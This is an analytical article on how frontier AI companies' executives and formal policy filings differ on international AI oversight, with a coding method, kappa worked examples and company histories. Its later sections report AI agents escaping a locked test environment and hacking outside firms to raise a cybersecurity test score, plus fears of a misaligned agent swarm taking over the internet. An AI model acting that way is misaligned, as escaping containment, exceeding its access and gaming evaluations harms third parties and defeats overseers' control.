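# Frontier AI companies on global AI governance: executives' statements compared with formal policy submissions

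## The two records and the institutions that receive them

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, state their views on regulation in two records. The first is executive statements, which are the speeches, interviews, testimony, posts and essays that executives produce under their own names. The second is formal submissions, which are the documents a company sends to a public body in response to a consultation or a request for comment. Both contain passages on international oversight, meaning any arrangement in which more than one state sets, checks or enforces conditions on AI development. Comparing them can show whether a company's support for such oversight changes with the audience.

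On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that AI safety standards need global cooperation (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). In its submission to the US government of 13 March 2025, OpenAI had asked for a plan to "ensure that American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

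These two documents are not enough to show that OpenAI tells the world one thing and Washington another. They are a year and a half apart and had very different audiences. Altman was addressing foreign ministers, while the company's policy staff were answering officials who had asked how to keep America dominant. The two positions are also compatible, at least on paper, since someone can want American companies to stay ahead and still want countries to share reports of accidents. Neither document is an Anthropic filing, and settling the question requires documents from more companies, as well as some knowledge of the institutions that receive them.

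### The six companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google develops its Gemini models largely at Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that Demis Hassabis runs. Microsoft sells AI through its office software and cloud services, builds some of its own models and was for years OpenAI's largest backer. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that outside developers could download and run themselves. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, makes the Grok models.

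None of the six companies depends on written submissions to reach a government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a working lunch at the G7 summit in June to which France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each have an executive on a new UN-backed commission that pairs company leaders with heads of state. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Conversations like those at the G7 lunch leave little record, but outsiders can read and date the filings.

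### The bodies that executives cite as models

Executives who call for international oversight often name an existing body as the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come up repeatedly. Their powers differ so much that the choice of model largely determines what an executive is proposing.

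The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, has the strongest powers. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires each of the 186 member states without nuclear weapons to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and let the agency verify that none goes into weapons, as Liou explains in *Legally bound*. Most of these states have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. But inspectors cannot force their way in. Since the United States and Israel bombed sites in Iran in June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of them, and Western governments were still pressing for access last month,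 as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspection, but each volunteers a list of facilities from which the agency may choose. The United States and China are among the five, so an AI agency closely modelled on the IAEA would bind the two leading AI countries least.

ICAO, a UN agency rooted in a 1944 convention, helps its 193 member states agree on technical standards for civil aviation. The states then write the standards into their own rules, and ICAO calls interpreting and applying them a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state. *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, an explainer from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), describes ICAO as "not a global regulator". The agency carries out audits, but it cannot close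 a country's airspace or impose sanctions. After Belarus reportedly forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk in May 2021 and a journalist was among those taken off the plane, ICAO expressed strong concern and called an urgent meeting of its council, while the European Union imposed sanctions.

Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess the science of climate change for governments, and 195 governments are now members. Hundreds of volunteer scientists review the published literature and grade how certain each finding is, but they do no new research for the panel. The IPCC (2024) describes its reports as relevant to policy without telling policymakers what to do. Because the panel has no inspectors and sets no standards for anyone's conduct, an executive who asks for "an IPCC for AI" is asking for a common account of the evidence, which is useful but much less than oversight by inspectors.

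### How a consultation works

In a consultation, a public body invites comments before it makes a decision. The request that OpenAI answered in March 2025 shows the steps.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science and technology staff, requested comments through NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research. The notice appeared on 6 February 2025 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March.

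OSTP set the plan's purpose before asking for comments. The plan would define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare private companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Within that purpose, respondents could write about any AI policy. The notice's long list of example topics included chips, data centres, safety standards, export controls and "international collaboration", so a company could recommend an international body under a listed topic. But it had only 15 pages, and it was writing to an office that had just stated its interest in American dominance.

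Every reply had to name the person or organisation behind it and include a sentence approving it for public release. OpenAI's came from Christopher Lehane, then its vice president for global affairs. This is one reason to keep the two records apart. A letter from the head of policy is the company's position, though it may not include everything the chief executive believes. When Altman thinks aloud in an interview, listeners may wonder whether the company agrees.

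The White House published more than 10,000 comments online in April 2025. Respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Just Security. The public archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 replies. Before publication, staff removed duplicates, off-topic replies and any proprietary, copyrighted or sensitive personal material they found.

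The comments had almost no legal effect. OSTP promised to take them "into consideration", and the notice ruled out treating any reply as an offer that could become a contract. Recommending a duty did not bind a company to it. The White House's resulting *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed OSTP to issue another request for information, this time about federal regulations that hinder AI. OpenAI's filing of 27 October 2025 went to the same office, now addressed to its director, Michael Kratsios.

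Asking for strict international rules in such a proceeding has no legal consequences for a company, so a request is weaker evidence that the company wants them than support for a bill would be. For the same reason, a company's failure to ask for them is harder to attribute to fear of legal consequences.

### Proceedings in Washington, at the UN and in Brussels

In the United States, companies answer requests like this one and also lobby Congress and the state legislatures on bills, which can create duties that courts will enforce. The federal government's own arrangements for frontier models are formally voluntary. According to Tanner and colleagues, an executive order of 2 June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and expressly disclaims any licensing scheme.

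Two UN settings matter for the companies. Executives have briefed the Security Council, whose 15 members are responsible for international peace and security. The Council can impose binding measures on states, but a briefing has no binding force. Written submissions go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the General Assembly created for all 193 member states. A company takes on no obligation by writing to it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI, whereas most other groups of respondents put safety first. The forum has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

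The UN has already built something close to the IPCC model in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which sits alongside the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members presented their first report in Geneva. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The European Union has the most legal force of the institutions covered here. The European Commission drafts laws and invites comment on them, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt the text. The main law, the AI Act, directly binds companies that sell AI in the EU, so a company's submission in Brussels can affect what duties it will have and when they begin. Because 27 states made the Act together, it also counts as international oversight on a regional scale.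 In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

### The US government's rejection of global AI governance

In 2023, five of the six companies sent comments, or could have sent them, to an administration in Washington that wanted to regulate AI. President Joe Biden signed an order on safe and trustworthy AI that October. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his inauguration day, and three days later signed the order that called for the AI Action Plan. The companies that replied in March 2025 knew what the new administration wanted. OpenAI opened its letter with a sentence about America's "global dominance" from Trump's order.

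After those replies, the Security Council held a debate on AI on 24 September 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for coherent global regulatory frameworks, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and China's representative wanted the UN to play a central role. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, contains the full speech, in which Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. Several of the companies' executives cite that same danger when they ask for oversight.

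In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judged that the United States was alone in pushing back at the UN that month, and that Kratsios was signalling doubt even about voluntary compacts. "Alone" is a little strong, because Russia's representative told the same Council meeting that AI fitted poorly with the Council's mandate. But Russia objected only to the venue, whereas the American objection was to the whole idea.

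Kratsios repeated this position in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, as head of the US delegation to an AI summit. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying the administration had already said so "many times". When the Global Dialogue met in Geneva that July, the US sent a senior OSTP adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The administration does make international agreements about AI when it can set the terms. In June 2026 it got 34 other countries to back a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach, at a summit on supply chains for chips and rare earths that Tanner and colleagues also describe. Kratsios had told the Security Council that the way forward lay in "dealmaking and diplomacy" and in exports of American technology. A company could therefore propose cooperation among allies without contradicting the White House, but it could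 not do the same with a proposal for a UN agency with inspectors.

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. Guterres had asked the same day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had already urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

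Earlier in September, after Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, Trump wrote on social media that the administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over such companies, and singled out Amodei. Roytburg recalls that the Pentagon had previously designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. A company that asks Washington for international oversight is therefore appealing to officials who have publicly rejected the idea and can delay its next product.

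## How to classify a statement about international oversight

Most phrases that executives use about international oversight could describe several proposals. "Coordination" might mean that governments exchange test results, or that they jointly cap the pace of development. A researcher who wants to know whether a company asks for less in Washington than its chief executive asks for on stage has to write classification rules before reading the texts, then apply the same rules to both. Climate researchers have studied corporate lobbying this way since 2015, and their method is a good place to start.

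### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap is a non-profit think tank whose database, LobbyMap, covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations in September 2024. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a grid for each company. The rows are policy questions, such as carbon taxes or the UN climate process. The columns are kinds of source, such as consultation replies, statements by the chief executive and the company's website. Analysts enter each piece of evidence in a cell, with the exact quotation, and score it from +2 (strong support) to −2 (opposition). They score it against an outside benchmark, usually IPCC findings, or a government's proposal if the company is commenting on one.

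Software then combines the cells into a score from 0 to 100. Consultation replies and chief executives' statements carry the most weight among the sources, and positions on specific policies count for more than general ones. An empty cell doesn't lower the score, because the software spreads its weight over the rest of the row. InfluenceMap (2024) scores how hard a company lobbies and the positions of its trade associations separately. It also rates how accurately companies report their own lobbying, which is the measure closest to comparing public claims with conduct.

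Most of this method can be applied to AI, except for the benchmark and the single combined score. Climate analysts can rely on an intergovernmental panel's account of what limiting warming requires, but governments have no agreed account of how much international oversight AI needs. A scale for AI can therefore measure how much oversight a company asks for, but not whether it asks for the right amount. A combined score would hide any gap between executives' statements and company filings. If a chief executive's statements scored +2 and the company's filings scored −2, the average would be zero.

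### From document to strength level

The coder, who classifies the documents, first splits each one into passages that contain a request for a government, a company or a new body to do something. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examined eight promises that AI companies had made to the Biden administration. The promises were too broad to mark as kept or broken, so they split them into 30 smaller tests, each a verbatim excerpt from the original.

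Sentences that only describe the world stay out. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, observes that AI models and expertise "move globally". That is a premise, and the request comes later. (Lehane was by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

Each request then gets a strength level from 0 to 4. OpenAI's documents alone contain an example of every level. They include Lehane's essay and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The latter is a policy paper, meaning a proposal for law or institutions that a company publishes itself rather than submits to a consultation. The examples of levels 3 and 4 come from 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people.

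| Level | What the company seeks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No international arrangement | Mandatory safety rules from the US Congress (Lehane) |
| 1 | Sharing information | Trusted channels between democratic nations (OpenAI) |
| 2 | Common voluntary standards | Compatible safety frameworks in those nations (OpenAI) |
| 3 | Outside checking of compliance | An international authority that inspects systems and requires audits (OpenAI's leaders, 2023) |
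| 4 | Binding rules, or power to slow or stop development | The same authority's power to restrict deployment (OpenAI's leaders, 2023) |

The scale measures how much authority would rest with more than one state. Lehane's example is at level 0 because a single country would set the strict rules he is asking for. A modest exchange of test results between two governments scores 1, higher than a demanding national law.

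When a passage fits several levels, the coder records the lowest and notes the highest. The coder bases the level on the powers the speaker describes, regardless of which agency the speaker names as a model. In February 2026 Altman said the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The IAEA sends inspectors, which is level 3, but Altman wanted the new body for "international coordination" and for responding quickly to change, neither of which requires inspectors. The coder therefore records level 1 and notes level 3 as the highest.

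### Four facts to record beside the level

Very different proposals can share a level. According to Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy*, Google's submission on the AI Action Plan called for American leadership in setting global standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This is level 2, the same as OpenAI's compatible safety frameworks, but Google was worried that restrictive foreign rules would put American companies at a disadvantage. The coder therefore also records the subject of each request: safety for OpenAI's frameworks, market access for Google's standards, and security where the aim is to protect models, chips or data centres from theft and hostile states.

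The coder also notes which states would take part, because an arrangement among the United States and its allies leaves out China. The coder separately notes whom the arrangement would bind. The IAEA's agreements bind governments, while some executives have proposed bodies with authority over companies.

Conditions are the hardest of the four facts to handle. Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. Their support is conditional on rivals slowing down too. InfluenceMap gives −1 to support with major caveats, the same score it gives a company that does not support the policy. That would be too harsh here, because if each developer is afraid to slow down alone, it is sensible to ask for an agreement that binds them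 all. But a condition can also be an excuse, since a company that will accept limits only after China does may expect never to face them. The wording seldom shows which it is, so the coder records the condition and does not change the level.

### Three hard cases

Near the end of the September essay, Lehane writes that "compatible international standards will be necessary". "Compatible" is weaker than "common", since two countries can each keep their own rules as long as a developer can obey both. The paragraph follows a discussion of industry-led standards. Lehane also uses "mandatory" several times for American rules but never for international ones. These details suggest that the statement belongs at level 2.

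Lehane also wants governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Stopping development belongs to level 4, but a shared rule about when to stop is only a standard until somebody can enforce it, and Lehane proposes no international body with that power. The entry is therefore level 2 with an upper limit of 4, on safety, with the participating states unspecified. It also needs a note on sequence, because Lehane argues that the United States must set credible standards at home to lead abroad.

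The second case is the "US-led international forum" that Altman proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. According to the passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set accepted standards (level 2), analyse capabilities and risks (level 1), and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and "follow the rules". The last job is harder to classify. Losing access to the best models would be a real penalty, and someone would have to decide who had broken the rules, but the quoted sentences do not specify who. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary on the proposal that AI executives had taken to the G7 in June, urged leaders to add enforceability, which suggests that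 the June proposal lacked it.

Level 2 is the safer entry. The upper limit is 4, because Altman also wrote that the forum could be a "governance mechanism over the labs". A coder could still defend a 3 by arguing that conditional access makes no sense without checks. "US-led" goes under participation and does not affect the level. Where possible, the coder should take such details from the speaker's own text. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) described the same idea as a forum "potentially helmed by the US", which leaves it unclear whether American leadership was part of the proposal.

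The third case is a body that would make it possible to slow frontier development but has no stated power to order it. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call for an international organisation that "helps coordinate leading AI efforts" (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist). One of its goals would be to "make it possible" for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". An organisation could do this by publishing measurements that let rivals trust one another, or by ordering a halt. Altman and Pachocki don't state what powers it would have. Because they also favour shared safety standards, the passage gets level 2 with an upper limit of 4.

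Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* shows how easily a paraphrase can raise a statement's level. The article describes an organisation that would "oversee AI development" and slow it down if necessary. In the original statement, the organisation would help others to coordinate, and "the world" would slow development.

OpenAI had published its policy paper on 2 June, six days before this memo. The paper is narrower on participation, since OpenAI asks "democratic nations" to work together, whereas the memo's wording is "the world". But it goes further on checking compliance. OpenAI suggests that the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, could in time help governments "assess whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That is close to level 3. Recording only the participants or only the level would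 therefore give a misleading comparison of the two documents.

### When silence counts

A submission may not mention international oversight. Earlier scoring systems treat missing evidence in opposite ways. InfluenceMap leaves an empty cell out of the calculation. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on a test whenever they found no adequate document, so a 0 could mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing adequate evidence. Conversely, 14 of their 16 companies got full marks for watermarking AI-made audio and images, in many cases because the company made no models that generate them.

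When a filing does not mention international oversight, it is better to record the silence separately than to ignore it or score it as opposition. Silence can be useful evidence when comparing statements with filings, but it does not by itself show that a company opposes oversight. It should count as evidence only if the consultation invited the subject, the company had room to raise it, and the company raised other international matters. The last condition excludes filings that dealt only with domestic policy, where the omission means little.

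OpenAI's March 2025 filing meets all three conditions. The government's notice had invited the subject. OpenAI used all 15 permitted pages but had room for a sentence on safety, since it spent about three of them sorting countries into tiers for export controls. (Space was even less of a constraint for Google, whose submission ran to 12 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025).) OpenAI also raised many other international matters, including coordinated bans on Huawei chips.

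OpenAI also proposed a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partners, who would agree on common standards to protect data centres and the technology. By the rules above, that is a level 2 request about security. OpenAI therefore wanted allied governments to set some conditions together, but it said nothing about international oversight of safety. It came closest in a bullet point, where it asked Washington to represent American companies' interests in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage "pro-growth" policies among foreign regulators.

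A statement should be classified as opposition to international oversight only if it explicitly objects to such oversight. In one filing, OpenAI asked the government to prevent "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". That request objects to foreign copyright law, so it should not be classified as opposition to international oversight.

### Whether two coders agree

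Since passages like Altman's forum leave room for judgment, two people should code the same documents separately. Suppose that coders A and B each mark 40 passages as supporting international oversight or not, with these invented results:

| | B: support | B: no support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: support | 15 | 3 |
| A: no support | 1 | 21 |

They agree on 36 of the 40 passages, or 0.90. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. A marks support 18 times (0.45) and B 16 times (0.40). If both had marked at random at those rates, they would agree on support with probability 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 and on its absence with probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, which makes 0.51 in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the coders actually covered:

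κ = (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.80

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 judgments, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. The companies' average final score was about 53%. If each scorer had also awarded the point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about 50% of judgments by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.51. However, the researchers sensibly required each scorer to supply a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole team discussed disagreements before settling the final scores. Coders should calculate kappa before such a discussion, because the discussion resolves their disagreements.

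Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is rare, as support for international oversight may well be in filings about American policy. Suppose A and B both find support in one passage, each finds it in two that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 35. They still agree on 90% of passages, but chance agreement is now 0.86 and kappa falls to 0.28. Publishing the full table of counts alongside kappa lets readers see why. For the five strength levels, a weighted kappa is better because it counts a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4.

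### Matching a statement with a filing

The coder can safely compare a statement with a filing only after this coding. Both should come from the same company and roughly the same time, and the coder should record the audience for each. Timing matters because a company that openly changes its position between the two has not contradicted itself. For instance, between OpenAI's March 2025 filing and Altman's appearance at the Security Council, Lehane wrote that a recent jump in AI capabilities had led OpenAI to support some California bills it had previously declined to endorse.

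Strictly speaking, a company contradicts itself when it asks one audience for an arrangement and opposes the same arrangement before another. A drop from level 3 to level 1, or a silence that meets the three conditions, counts as a difference, which can have several explanations.

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a campaign page, shows the problem with comparing unmatched statements. One entry lists Amodei's view that governments around the world should create testing and auditing regimes under "What They Say", and lobbying over testing and auditing in California under "What They Do". These may conflict, but the page shows neither the dates nor the audiences, and a person can support audits in general while objecting to one state's version. The page is also, by its own description, a collection of inconsistent statements, so it omits consistent ones and readers cannot tell how typical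 the entries are. Coding every request in a document, flattering or not, protects against this kind of selective quotation.

Counting keywords can mislead just as badly, although it looks more objective. A search for "international" in OpenAI's 2025 filing finds a passage on copyright and the full name of ISO, which appears in a paragraph about testing software for federal agencies. The search misses the Compact for AI, the filing's clearest proposal for several governments to set standards together, because OpenAI described the compact's members as "allies and partner nations".

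Statements from trade associations require the same caution. Business Roundtable replied to the Action Plan request on behalf of more than 200 chief executives from nearly every sector of the American economy. Its letter shows the position the association was willing to take for all of them, but any one member might have written something stronger or weaker. InfluenceMap scores each association separately, then rates how closely a company is linked to it. The link is stronger if the company has a seat on the association's board and weaker if the company has publicly disagreed with the association.

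## What executives have asked for, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders made their strongest request for international oversight in May 2023, and none of Altman's later requests clearly goes as far. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, at first proposed only American laws but have since offered to slow or pause development if rivals abroad do the same.

### OpenAI

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. When a senator asked which reforms he would choose with a free hand, he proposed only domestic measures. He wanted a new US agency that would license any AI development above a certain scale and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts.

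Altman was vaguer about the rest of the world. In written testimony, he suggested that policymakers consider licensing on a global scale, including "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms and standard-setting". At the hearing he cited the IAEA as a precedent and conceded that the idea sounded naive, but argued that it could work because very few companies make the chips that large models need. The United States has power over those companies, he argued, so it could set standards that other countries would have to join. The request scores level 2 because it covers standards, with an upper limit of 4 because a global licence would be binding. In the same session, Altman rejected a six-month pause, preferring audits and safety standards to what he called "a calendar clock pause".

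Six days later Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, on the company's website. They thought the leading developers would need some coordination, and gave two examples. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, with a new organisation to back the cap.

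That organisation would be "something like an IAEA". It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. The founders said companies could start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put those parts into law. The agency would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

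This is level 4, and it needs no upper limit because the founders listed the powers themselves. But they said the world would need the agency "eventually", and only for superintelligence. It would not have covered anything OpenAI was selling in 2023, so it would have burdened the company less than strict rules on its existing products.

In a memo to the general public, published on 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in an eventual international organisation, and that commercial and national competition made shared safety standards necessary. Slowing frontier AI development was now an explicit purpose of the organisation, but the memo no longer listed the organisation's powers, so it scores only level 2, with an upper limit of 4. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found the request awkward given the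 company's own goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki defend this goal by arguing that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard research problem that will need AI help. That is partly reasonable, but an automated researcher could speed up work on capabilities as easily as work on safety.

Later in June, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, and discussed common standards for advanced models. SiliconANGLE reported that accounts of the talks credited Altman with the idea of an international forum, which he set out in the Financial Times on 1 July. The United States would lead the forum, which would bring together government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman offered three models for it: aviation safety rules, international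 financial standards and the IAEA. Of the three, only the IAEA inspects facilities directly. Aviation and financial standards mostly leave enforcement to each state, so they fit the forum's level of 2 better than the IAEA does.

Altman's tone changed again that month. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training because of the breach, and quotes Altman telling an investment podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". His statement gets no level because it was a prediction, not a request. In September Pachocki published an essay that called for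 "extreme caution", and Altman reposted it, calling it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Altman spoke to the Security Council on 23 September, straight after Bengio. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman told the ministers that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards across countries for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, quick reporting of incidents by developers, and secure communication channels among governments, infrastructure operators and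 technical experts.

Incident reports and secure channels are level 1. The standards are level 2 with an upper limit of 3, because Altman wanted them to let countries "verify compliance" but did not say who would verify it or what would happen if a company failed. He also asked that the standards not lock in the existing leaders and that they suit developers of both open and closed models, perhaps because he expected critics to say that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow.

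### Anthropic

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023 and recommended that the US government secure the AI supply chain and test and audit powerful models. In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay that again asked for controls on chip exports to China, along with safety research and transparency rules. Amodei argued, in Semafor's summary, that democracies had to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. Both statements are level 0. Export controls have large effects abroad but give other states no say over AI development.

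In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why the requests had been so modest. Transparency laws and export controls had "felt like all that was possible" while the dangers were still hypothetical. Now that the dangers were real, he wanted a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block the release of an unsafe model. This proposal is strict, but it also sits at level 0 because he wrote mainly about American policy. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

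Anthropic made its first substantial international request that same month, on 4 June, when Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, published *When AI builds itself*. Most of the paper is evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. For example, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Favaro and Clark worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human work, and they discuss possible responses in the closing pages.

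Several headlines reported that the company wanted a pause, among them SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Favaro and Clark asked for something weaker, namely that the world should have the option of one. They set out what a real pause would need:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
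- Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest of these. Even the lower standard of detecting a violation is harder to meet for AI than for most weapons. A developer can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it uses have many innocent uses. A developer that secretly continues while others pause may also take the lead. Favaro and Clark took some encouragement from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites, but they noted that such regimes took decades to build, and they did not think there would be that much time with AI. They saw little use in a pause by one company, because it would change little except which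 company was ahead.

Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the means of verification existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This conditional support requires nothing of the company until its rivals agree and somebody solves the verification problem, which may have no solution. However, Anthropic also undertook to help build the verification systems, which a company hoping never to pause would have good reason to avoid. The request scores level 3 with an upper limit of 4. A strict coder could object that the paper describes an agreement among developers and never specifies what states would do, although its comparison with an arms control treaty suggests a role for them.

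Amodei went further on 12 September and called for AI development to slow down, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of AI agents could act together against outside targets. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

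The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once and wanted governments to require the other companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult (competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products). Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

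Of the three steps, embedded evaluators are level 0 because they don't require a second state. The agreement among democracies is level 2, with an upper limit of 4 if governments enforced the speed limits. Coordination with authoritarian governments is level 1, with an upper limit of 4, because it could mean anything from exchanging test results to a treaty. The plan's firmest commitment therefore involves the least international oversight. Amodei was also careful to define "pacing" so that companies can keep training models, as long as they take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

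Eleven days later Amodei addressed the Security Council by video. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he recommended starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The proposal is hard to classify, but level 2 seems about right, with an upper limit of 4 because it is a ban. Governments can announce a ban in a non-binding declaration, and this one would restrict a use of AI without limiting development. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited the weapons themselves since the 1970s but has no inspectorate, so the new agreement would add most if it included verification. It is hard to think of an AI agreement that the Council's permanent members, each of which can veto a binding measure, would find easier to accept. Amodei told them that "no company and no nation can manage this alone", according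 to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

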